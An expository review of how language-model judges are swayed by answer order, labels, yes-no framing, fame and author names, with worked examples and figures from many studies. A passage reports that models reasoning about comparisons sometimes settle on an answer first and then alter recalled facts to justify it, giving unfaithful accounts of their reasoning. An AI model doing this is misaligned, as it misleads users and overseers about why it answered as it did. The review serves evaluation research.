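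If the pattern extends to people, a model would tend to pick the first-named of two celebrated composers but the second-named of two mediocre ones. A tester who used only famous names would then misjudge the bias among lower-ranked people.

### Robust preference, fragile preference and indifference

A flip can mean that the judge had no preference, or that it had one and the order overrode it. Yin and colleagues separate these cases by asking at two temperatures, using both orders equally often:

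- **Robust preference:** the same candidate wins in both orders at temperature 0, and wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- **Fragile preference:** the order decides the winner at temperature 0, but one candidate wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- **Indifference:** the order decides the winner at temperature 0, and each candidate wins half the time at temperature 1.

Their worked example assigns each option a utility, a number for how much the judge values it. Suppose the judge gives Mozart 5 and Bach 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever is named first.

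Suppose a model scores Bach at 5.1 and Mozart at 5, then adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever composer is named first. At temperature 0, it picks the one with the higher total. When Mozart is named first, he wins by 5.2 to 5.1, even though Bach's score is higher without the bonus. When Bach is named first, he wins by 5.3 to 5. The order decides the result whenever the bonus is larger than the gap between the candidates' scores. If Bach's score were 5.3 before the bonus, he would win in either position and the preference would be robust.

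The example represents temperature 1 by adding a random number to the first candidate's total, with every value from −0.4 to 0.4 equally likely. When Mozart is named first, he wins if the number is at least −0.1. That covers 0.5 of the 0.8-wide range, so his chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and Bach's is 0.375. When Bach is named first, he wins if the number is at least −0.3, so his chance is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Over both orders, Bach wins (0.375 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.625 of the time. Each would win half the time if the two were worth the same, so the result reveals the fragile preference for Bach.

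The method can fail when the bias is very strong. If the bonus were 0.6, the random number could never offset it, and the composer named first would always win. Each composer would then win half the time at temperature 1, and the results would show no preference even though the judge rated Bach higher. This may have happened with the weak résumés, where the one listed second won almost every time even at temperature 1.

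### Labels and pooled prompts

In many swap tests the first candidate is always "A" and the second "B", so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied letter and position separately. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked whether the second or third was more similar to the first. They wrote 32 versions of each question, varying the order, the labels, the wording and whether the model had to explain its answer.

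GPT-4 chose the first of the two options 63% of the time. It did so 54% of the time when the options were labelled with letters, and 73% when they were labelled with symbols such as % and *. The model also favoured the label "B" over "C". Replacing letters with symbols reduced this label bias but increased the bias towards the first option.

A second experiment, with 64,800 trials, used single words instead of lists. GPT-4 chose the first option 64.29% of the time, and 63.82% when told that the order and labels were random. Being told this made Llama 3.1 favour the second option instead.

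Pooling the prompts did remove the lean. For each question in the first experiment, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions. They had assigned the labels Set 2 and Set 3 at random, so an unbiased judge should choose each about half the time. After pooling, GPT-4 chose Set 2 in 50.01% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 50.06%. Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) presents these figures as if they came from the 64,800 trials.

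The researchers also found that pooling improved accuracy on single words, as measured by a rough computer estimate of similarity in meaning. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the sizes of these biases are weak evidence about current models.

### Does order only break ties?

If order mattered only when a judge had no preference, it would distort a ranking very little, because it would move only candidates the judge rated equal.

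Some evidence supports this view. The median flip rate is higher on the harder JudgeBench. Shaik and colleagues also found that the verdict from the original order was right on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of flipped ones. The second range is less informative than it looks, because a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the correct answer appears equally often first and second, accuracy on flipped pairs will be about 50% regardless of the judge's ability.

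Yin and colleagues tested the claim by asking about each of their close pairs 600 times at temperature 1. The order had decided the winner for all 12 colour pairs at temperature 0, but the repeated answers showed a statistically significant preference in 8 of them, and in 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. Some of these preferences were as slight as 54% to 46% and could be chance, but the strongest were about two to one, so in those cases the order was overriding a real preference.

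The results with "equal" as an allowed answer support the same conclusion. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini still changed its choice on 42.1% of pairs when the candidates were swapped. It may have been biased against answering "equal", but a model that could detect its own lack of preference should have given that answer more often.

Zarei and colleagues tested whether flips were more common when the summaries were more similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, flipped pairs had an average similarity of 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. They still favour the view that judges use position as a fallback, because all the summaries were so alike that the judges had little else to base a choice on. The comparison is a weak test of this view because it included no clearly unequal pairs.

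The tie-breaking account is therefore partly right. Order matters most in close comparisons, but it can also reverse a preference. A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts may flip when the order changes. Shaik and colleagues predicted flips better from the model's internal activity just before its verdict than from its stated confidence, its choice and other visible signs combined.

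### Longer lists

Two names can be listed in two orders, three in six, and ten in 3,628,800. A tester cannot try every order of a long list, so they have to use a random sample of orders.

The few results on lists are mixed. Yin and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four colours and found strong preferences for particular positions in all three models. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 ranked musical products for a customer and placed the right one higher when it came 1st in the prompt than when it came 10th or 20th. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) similarly reports that search results were ranked less well when the relevant passage was not at the start.

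By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models choose one song from a list of 48. Most spread their choices almost evenly across the 48 positions, and only GPT-4o mini and the small Gemma 3 4B had a modest preference for early ones. Order may have mattered little partly because picking one song is easier than ranking all 48.

A model that favors no position on average can still give unstable rankings, because opposite shifts can cancel out, as they can in pairwise comparisons. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) compared models' rankings of the same candidates in shuffled orders and found that reducing the average advantage of particular positions was not enough to make the rankings consistent. A list of the ten greatest composers could therefore change after a shuffle even if the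 model had no general preference for names near the top.

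## Asking for the greater or the lesser, and the pull of famous names

The question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" has a correct answer, unlike a question about which composer is greater. A tester can then ask the model for the length of each river. If the model gives the right lengths but picks the wrong river, the error has some cause other than a lack of knowledge.

### Comparing things that have a number

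Lehmann and colleagues ran this check in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They compared items on ten attributes: river length, mountain height, building height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, chilli pepper heat, the atomic number of elements, and the social media followings of famous people. They paired each item with one from the lower half of its list and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of close and easy comparisons.

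The researchers wrote six question templates for every attribute, three asking for the larger item ("Which river is longer?") and three for the smaller ("Which river is shorter?"). With both orders of the names, each pair had 12 prompts. They also asked for each item's value in three wordings and kept the estimate the model was most confident in. All ten models were open, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

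Ranking a pair by the model's own estimates was consistently more accurate than asking the model to choose. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had better estimates than some much larger models but chose less accurately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their poor choices.

Models were generally more accurate when asked for the larger item than for the smaller one, though the gap was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3 32B. When the direction of the question stayed the same, the three templates produced the same answer for most pairs, and larger models were more consistent.

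### Order, fame and word association

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues that models might be using instead of the numbers: the order of the names, popularity (estimated from page views) and word association. They measured word association by how much closer an item's name is to words like "longest" than to words like "shortest" in a model of which words occur in similar contexts. Ranking by word association would put the Red Fort, which is 33 metres high, above the 266-metre Colonius tower, and George Michael, with about 559,000 followers, above the actor Mackenyu, with about a million.

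These cues often point to the right answer, which makes their influence hard to detect. The more popular of two countries had the larger population 68% of the time, so a model that picks it may be relying on population data it learned or just on popularity. With chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more familiar.

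To separate the cues, the researchers recorded four facts about each comparison: whether the larger item was the more popular, whether it came first, whether it was more strongly associated with words for "large", and whether the model's own estimates ranked the pair correctly. These four yes-or-no facts have 16 possible combinations, and the researchers kept the same number of comparisons from each. The more popular item therefore comes first as often as the less popular one, so an effect of order can't be mistaken for an effect of fame.

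They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

If a model is right 60% of the time when the larger river is more famous and 50% of the time when it is less famous, the ratio of the two accuracies is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect.

Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Correct estimates mattered more as models grew, with a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest, but they mattered less than order in most of the smaller and mid-sized models.

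The ratios are not comparable between models, because a gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 from a base of 50% but 1.125 from a base of 80%. The effects of popularity and association are also small enough that an unmeasured feature could explain them.

### Why size and written-out reasoning help

Larger models were better at judging when to rely on their numerical estimates. They tended to follow the estimates when the two estimates were far apart, and to fall back on the cues when the estimates were inaccurate or varied between wordings. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern. This explains how a larger model can compare two items more accurately without knowing more about them.

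Reasoning in writing before answering raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, and raised the agreement between their choices and their own estimates by about as much. With this reasoning, all three cues had a negligible effect on the 8B and 32B models, but order remained decisive for the 1.7B model.

In many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, rather than compare numbers it already knew. The numbers it recalled while reasoning could also differ from the ones it gave when asked directly. In its direct estimates, Qwen3 32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When reasoning about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis, although its direct estimates made Grand Colombier the lower of the two.

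The study tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's leading models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including larger ones, on 4,834 pairs with known answers. They asked each model "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" ten times each and had it reason before answering. They counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

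By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs). Strong models can therefore avoid almost all gross contradictions when there is a fact to recall. When models did contradict themselves, they often changed the facts to fit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates depending on which way round the question was asked.

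### How strong is the pull of fame?

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how fame affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied the fame of the three wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

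The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one set of 874 questions:

| Model | Wrong answers picked at random | All more famous than the right one | All less famous than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

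Famous wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the two stronger models by about 9 percentage points compared with obscure ones. The three small models did no worse with famous wrong answers, and Gemma did slightly better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name with no connection to the question may be easy to rule out.

They put more weight on a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and choosing a popular answer. That figure overstates the pull of fame because, when every wrong answer is more famous than the right one, any mistake counts as choosing the more famous name, even if the model guessed at random.

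A model's judgment of who is famous seems to depend largely on how often the name appeared in its training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in that text, then asked the models to choose the more popular of two and to rate each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000.

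For people, the 32-billion-parameter model's pairwise ranking correlated with the number of mentions at 0.84, and its ratings at 0.76. Among the 200 most-mentioned people, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.13. Following the number of mentions was reasonable because the question was about popularity. But if the model uses the same information when asked about greatness, fame could influence pairwise comparisons more than ratings, which would offset some of the advantages of pairwise comparisons.

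### When the question contains "more" or "less"

A comparative word in a prompt can affect the answer. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems about two people, such as how many hours each spends cleaning in a week. Six models had to say in one word whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". Some prompts also included an irrelevant question or remark containing one of those words, such as "Person A often spends more".

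For each possible answer, the researchers counted how often a model gave it wrongly, as a share of all the problems where it would have been wrong. These are the results when a remark came at the end of the prompt:

| Word in the remark | GPT-4o-mini: wrong "more" | GPT-4o-mini: wrong "less" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: wrong "more" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: wrong "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remark | 69.5% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
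| "More" | 95.8% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| "Less" | 0.5% | 98.3% | 58.2% | 19.9% |

When the word in the remark was the wrong answer, GPT-4o-mini still gave it almost every time. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models generally shift towards the word used, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly moved the other way. The remark with "more" nearly quadrupled its wrong "less" answers. This may be because the remark described the first person and the answer described the second, so a hint that the first spends more implies that the second spends less. The results for "equal" fit this explanation, since the word means the same whichever person it describes, and the remark containing it raised Claude's wrong "equal" answers from 34% to 76%.

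Step-by-step reasoning brought most of the error rates below 30%. When the models had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed format, they often calculated correctly but then stated the comparison in the wrong direction, for instance answering "less" because the first person spent less than the second. A tester who asks for the lesser composer should therefore ask for a name, since "less" could refer to either candidate.

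Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which of the listed answers to a maths problem were correct, then which were incorrect. One problem asked for the largest whole number that meets a condition, and the options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 gave 9 as the correct answer, then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect.

Their score compares the options chosen as correct with those left over after removing the ones listed as incorrect:

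inconsistency = 1 − 2 × (options in both sets) / (size of first set + size of second set)

In the example, the first set is {9} and the second is {7, 8}. They share no numbers, so the inconsistency is 1, or 100%. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, the second set would have been {7, 8, 9} and the inconsistency would have been 1 − 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 50%.

On average, GPT-4 scored 40% and Llama 3 8B scored 80%. Repeating the test five times hardly changed the scores, so random variation between runs does not explain them. These scores are not flip rates, because an incomplete list of wrong answers counts against a model, as the 50% example shows. Empty replies also count against it, and they were common among the open models.

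Models that did worse on a separate test of negation also tended to be more inconsistent. GPT-4 improved when Ahn and Yin reminded it that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones, and when they showed it the reasoning behind each option. It was also more consistent with fewer options, so asking a model to choose between two composers may produce less inconsistency than asking which of ten were not great.

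Asking for the lesser candidate can improve a model's judgments. *GRP* (2025), a study of judges that compare two answers to a user's request, replaced "better" with "worse" in the question and took the answer not chosen as the winner. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited more from the change than a weaker judge did.

### Yes-no bias

The comparison can also be put as a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Bach greater than Mozart?" A judge that consistently ranks one composer above the other should give the opposite answer to "Was Mozart greater than Bach?" Some models, however, tend to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured this tendency in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The models were asked whether they approved of a course of action and, separately,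 whether they opposed it.

Huang describes the answers with this formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Applied to the two composers, the symbols have these meanings:

- **P** is the probability that the answer favours Bach, which means "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.
- **θ** is the judge's underlying preference, from −1 for Mozart to 1 for Bach. Huang estimated it from ratings on several scales, with no yes-or-no questions.
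- **m** is the pull of the question's form, here towards "yes". It is added when "yes" means Bach and subtracted when "yes" means Mozart.
- **s** is how gradually a preference turns into a definite answer. When it is small, even a slight preference gives nearly the same answer every time.
- **σ** is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Suppose a judge slightly prefers Bach, with θ = 0.1, m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. For the question "Was Bach greater than Mozart?", P is σ(0.4 / 0.2), or 0.88. For "Was Mozart greater than Bach?", P is σ(−0.2 / 0.2), or 0.27. The judge usually says "yes" to both, so a tester who asks only one question will find a clear preference for whichever composer that question names first. The two probabilities average 0.57, which correctly indicates a slight preference for Bach.

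If the judge strongly prefers Bach, with θ = 0.8, the same pull gives probabilities of 0.996 and 0.92, and the bias is hard to see. A test that uses only lopsided pairs can therefore make a biased judge look robust. Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias partly because it was nearly undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

Reversing the question still doesn't show whether a bias comes from a word or its position, because "yes" always comes first in "Answer yes or no", as the label "A" does in many swap tests. Huang therefore combined each version of the question with both "yes or no" and "no or yes". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91 with "yes" first, on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option. With "no" first, the position effect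 reverses, and the pull is −0.49.

Models may also tend to agree with a proposition, whatever word expresses agreement. To isolate this tendency, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as "A" and "B" and varied which one meant agreement. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the ordinary test, at −0.08, but a tendency of 0.42 to agree. This may be partly because a bias towards the word "no" offset that tendency in the ordinary test. The tendency appeared when Huang reversed the question by changing "approve" to "oppose". When he instead rewrote the whole question around the alternative course of action, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which could be chance.

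Every combination of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias of this kind. Reasoning reduced the largest biases, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6 the effect of the word remained after the effect of position was gone. A simpler remedy was to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. The replies gave a definite decision 97.5% of the time, two recording models agreed on 99.3% of them, and the results closely followed the preferences estimated from ratings.

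### From rivers to composers

A tester can apply the same consistency checks to greatness, by asking for both the greater and the lesser composer, using the swap test, and reversing yes-or-no questions. But building the balanced set for rivers requires knowing which river is longer, and there is no such known answer for greatness, so nobody can build a balanced set for it or calculate how much fame lowers a judge's accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to attributes without numerical values.

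The judge's own ratings are the nearest substitute for the missing numbers, and they can at least show that a choice is based on a very small difference. Yagubyan's two judges rated the rival responses an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference overall. When they had to choose, they still picked a winner, and they often changed their pick.

The cues could affect questions about greatness more than questions about rivers. Larger models relied on the cues when their numerical estimates were unreliable, and greatness has no numerical value to estimate. This is a guess based on the pattern in the numerical comparisons, and none of these experiments tests it.

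Relying on fame is also harder to dismiss as a mistake when the question is about greatness. Fame has no bearing on how long a river is, but lasting fame is part of what some people mean by greatness. A strong correlation between a model's verdicts and page views would therefore not prove that the model was using fame as a shortcut, and neither would its tendency to name a few celebrated people in reply to open questions. A better test is to ask about something narrower, such as skill in counterpoint, and see whether the model still picks the more famous composer when specialists would choose the other.

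"Shorter" is the exact opposite of "longer", but "a lesser composer" can also mean a minor one, and a judge may avoid applying the phrase to either Bach or Mozart. Huang's results changed with the method of reversal, so a tester should try both changing "greater" to "lesser" and swapping the names in a yes-or-no question.

Written-out reasoning may also help less when a model compares the greatness of composers than when it compares the lengths of rivers. For rivers, it prompts the model to recall two lengths and compare them, but for composers it prompts the model to recall arguments, and there are good ones for both. A model that contradicts itself about a film's release date must have said something false, whereas it could favor Bach for his counterpoint in one answer and Mozart for his operas in the next without saying anything untrue.

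## Naming the author of a work

A tester can change the author's name on a poem and leave the text the same. If the model's verdict then changes by more than it varies across repeated runs of the same prompt, the name caused the change.

### Swapping the labels

For a rating, the tester gives the judge the same text under two names and subtracts one average score from the other. For a choice between a passage by a person and one by a language model, the tester asks without labels, with correct labels and with the labels reversed. Then:

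effect of the labels = share choosing the AI passage under reversed labels − share choosing it under correct labels

A judge that ignores the labels scores 0 percentage points, and one that always picks the passage with the human label scores 100. The unlabelled version is a baseline.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran this test on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the book's plain opening version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched each style. The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 pieces, and each judged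 every model's versions against Queneau's.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI version:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, all models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

Without labels, the 13 models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4. Correct labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's versions by about 20 points, and reversed labels raised it by about 15. People's preferences shifted in the same direction but less than half as far, and every model showed a larger effect than the human average.

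These labels compared a celebrated writer with a chatbot, so the effect might have come from Queneau's fame. To check, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The effects were about as large. The experiment is good evidence of a preference for human authors over AI, but little evidence of how a judge treats a famous writer compared with an obscure one.

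In the second experiment, reversing the labels changed the chosen passage in 32.5% of 5,846 matched comparisons. Whichever passage was labelled human won both times in about 29% of comparisons, and whichever was labelled AI won both times in about 3%. These shares are calculated from their 32.5% total and their difference, the 25.8-point effect. Random variation would produce both kinds of change about equally often, so it can't explain such a lopsided result.

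The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the labels were correct and dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were reversed. The labels even affected a task with a checkable rule, a version of the story without the letter "e". Wright's translation never breaks the rule, and GPT-4's attempt breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's attempt in 11 of 38 cases when it was labelled as AI and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under the AI label. The samples are small, and language models of that period were poor at spelling tasks, which may have made them rely more on the label.

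### Smaller and less regular effects

Label effects are often much smaller when the judge rates one text at a time. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10, changing only the author given in the filename. Average scores were 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI model than when it named a person.

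Averages like these can hide larger changes in individual texts. In an earlier experiment with four texts that Popov wrote, naming Claude as the author, instead of a rival model, raised the score Sonnet gave an exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered the score it gave a book extract by 0.56. The average effect over the four texts was −0.10. Popov made 152 requests for each combination of text and filename, so random variation between requests can't explain the difference between the two texts.

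A label can affect a model's ratings without naming anyone. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rate one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. Chae and colleagues also matched selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it. On research proposals, the same labels raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

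The form of the question may explain part of the gap between these results and the 34-point effect. A pairwise comparison puts two opposed labels side by side, so a small bias can decide a close choice. The models also differ, since Haverals and Martin ran their tests in 2025. Nobody has yet given the newest models the Queneau test, so it's unclear whether they are less sensitive to labels.

The effect of naming an author probably also depends on what is being rated. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate how logical some news comments were. People gave comments containing fallacies an average of 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels. By contrast, *Label Effects*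 (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and model judges trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. Who wrote a text is relevant to how much to trust it, but not to whether its argument is valid.

### When the author has a nationality

Labels had their largest effects on opinions, in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from pandemic lockdowns to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no source given and once with each of nine sources: "a person", a person from the US, France or China, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

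When no source was named, average agreement was above 0.9 for every pairing of judge and writer. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement most. With that label, DeepSeek's average fell by 0.06 across all topics. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's average fell by 0.24, Grok 2's by 0.14 and o3-mini's by 0.03. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model lowered no judge's average by more than 0.01.

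Some individual ratings fell to 0 when the author's country was named. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when its author was "a person" and 0 when its author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 when its author was "a person" and 0 when its author was "a person from the USA".

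Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer which view to expect from someone of that nationality and mark down a statement that departs from it. General hostility to Chinese authors fits the data less well, because DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they carried the Chinese label. If the explanation is right, the judge rated how well the statement suited its author, although the prompt asked whether the judge agreed with it. The label might not have the same effect on a question about how well the statement was written.

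### Famous names and familiar passages

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* comes closer to measuring the effect of fame. Ratings of a company's business model were about 13 percentage points higher when the prompt included "Peter Thiel backs this model" or "Elon Musk backs this model" than when it named an unknown backer, Saeid Kazemi. Kazemi's name also suggests a different nationality, so fame may not explain the whole difference.

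Famous writers' names affect human readers too. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them.

Leaving out the author's name doesn't guarantee a blind test, because a model may recognize the text. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts ranging from literary novels to anonymous forum posts. In its written reasoning, the model named the author or the work for six of them, including four of the five literary extracts. Those four averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8.

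Moëll then took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and rewrote each one to weaken a single feature at a time, then all of them together. The table shows the average number of points lost on the ten-point scale, over five runs for DeepSeek R1 and one for a second model, QwQ:

| What the rewrite weakened | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
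| Sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| The author's voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All five together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the sentence structure lowered the scores DeepSeek R1 gave more than any other single change. Its reasoning often included praise for precise word choice, yet replacing the words with plainer ones barely affected the scores. The effects varied widely between authors. Simplifying the structure lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points, and removing the voice lowered Woolf's by 5.7 but Orwell's by only 0.4. The five losses shouldn't be added together, because the rewrites for structure and rhythm both break long sentences into short ones, and because a passage already near the bottom of the scale has few points left to lose. The combined loss was 5.6 points, while the separate losses sum to 8.1.

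All of these figures are harder to interpret because a model may recognize the work. Morrison's *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." The version with simpler vocabulary opens with "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." A model that knows the novel can still identify it, and may keep the score high because of Morrison's reputation. The version with every feature weakened begins "The house was bad", which drops the number and almost everything else that points to the book. The loss of 5.6 points could therefore reflect both worse prose and the model's failure to recognize a famous author.

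Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because some rewrites that left a passage identifiable still lowered its score. To estimate how much reputation matters, Moëll wrote new passages in the style of five famous authors. These averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were also worse writing. A cleaner test would apply the same rewrites to excellent passages by little-known authors. If simpler sentences still lowered scores by nearly three points and simpler words barely changed them, recognition would not explain the difference.

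### Is a label bias or evidence?

Whether a judge is wrong to use the author's name depends on the criterion. The author is irrelevant to which version avoids the letter "e", so any effect of the name on that judgment is a bias. But a judge asked which is the greater achievement may be wrong to ignore the author.

One argument for considering authorship is that it affects what a text means. The same sentence can be sincere from one writer and mocking from another. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which readers understood satire better when they knew the author's intention. Authorship also affects what a work achieved. If a student today wrote a fugue that could pass for one of Bach's, it would show great skill but little originality. Park and colleagues' measure of novelty could also give the same notes a lower score if they were written later.

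On the other side, William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley's "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) and Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author" are classic arguments against letting the author determine how a text is read. There is also a practical case for blind judgment. Critics admire Woolf because of passages like the one in Moëll's test, so a judge that raises the passage's score because Woolf wrote it counts the same merit twice. An equally good page by an unknown writer would not get that increase. The same objection applies to author and institution names on research papers.

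A name can also be a legitimate clue to quality when the judge can't assess the work fully. An experienced investor's support is some evidence that a business is sound, so part of the 13-point effect may be reasonable. The clue should count for less when the judge can see the whole work. In the Queneau experiment, the models could read both passages in full, and without labels they chose each about half the time. Those choices gave them no reason to expect the human version to match the style better, so a 34-point effect is hard to defend as a use of evidence.

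To compare craft, a tester should remove the names and ask the judge afterwards whether it recognizes either text. To compare achievement, the judge needs the true author and date of every work. Running both versions shows how much a ranking depends on who wrote each work. This check won't work for "Who was the greater composer, Bach or Mozart?", because the question can't be asked without the names. Two unlabelled scores would only show which piece the judge prefers.

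## Historical and political figures

Researchers have asked language models many questions about famous people, but they have usually varied the language or the model rather than the wording, so there is little direct evidence of how paraphrasing a question changes the answer.

### The same few names

Goethals and Rhue (2025), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest composer?" The questions combined 15 professions, including "leader" and "person", with five adjectives: "greatest", "most influential", "most important", "most famous" and "most impactful". The researchers asked each model every question five times in each of ten languages and collected 11,250 answers. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, and another program picked out the names.

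The table shows how often the two most common names came up for six of the professions:

| Profession | Most common name | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | Alan Turing, 96.4% | John von Neumann, 48.5% |
| Economist | Adam Smith, 96.3% | John Maynard Keynes, 69.2% |
| Composer | Mozart, 86.5% | Beethoven, 82.3% |
| Person | Einstein, 74.1% | Jesus, 70.8% |
| Political figure | Gandhi, 71.2% | Mandela, 61.9% |
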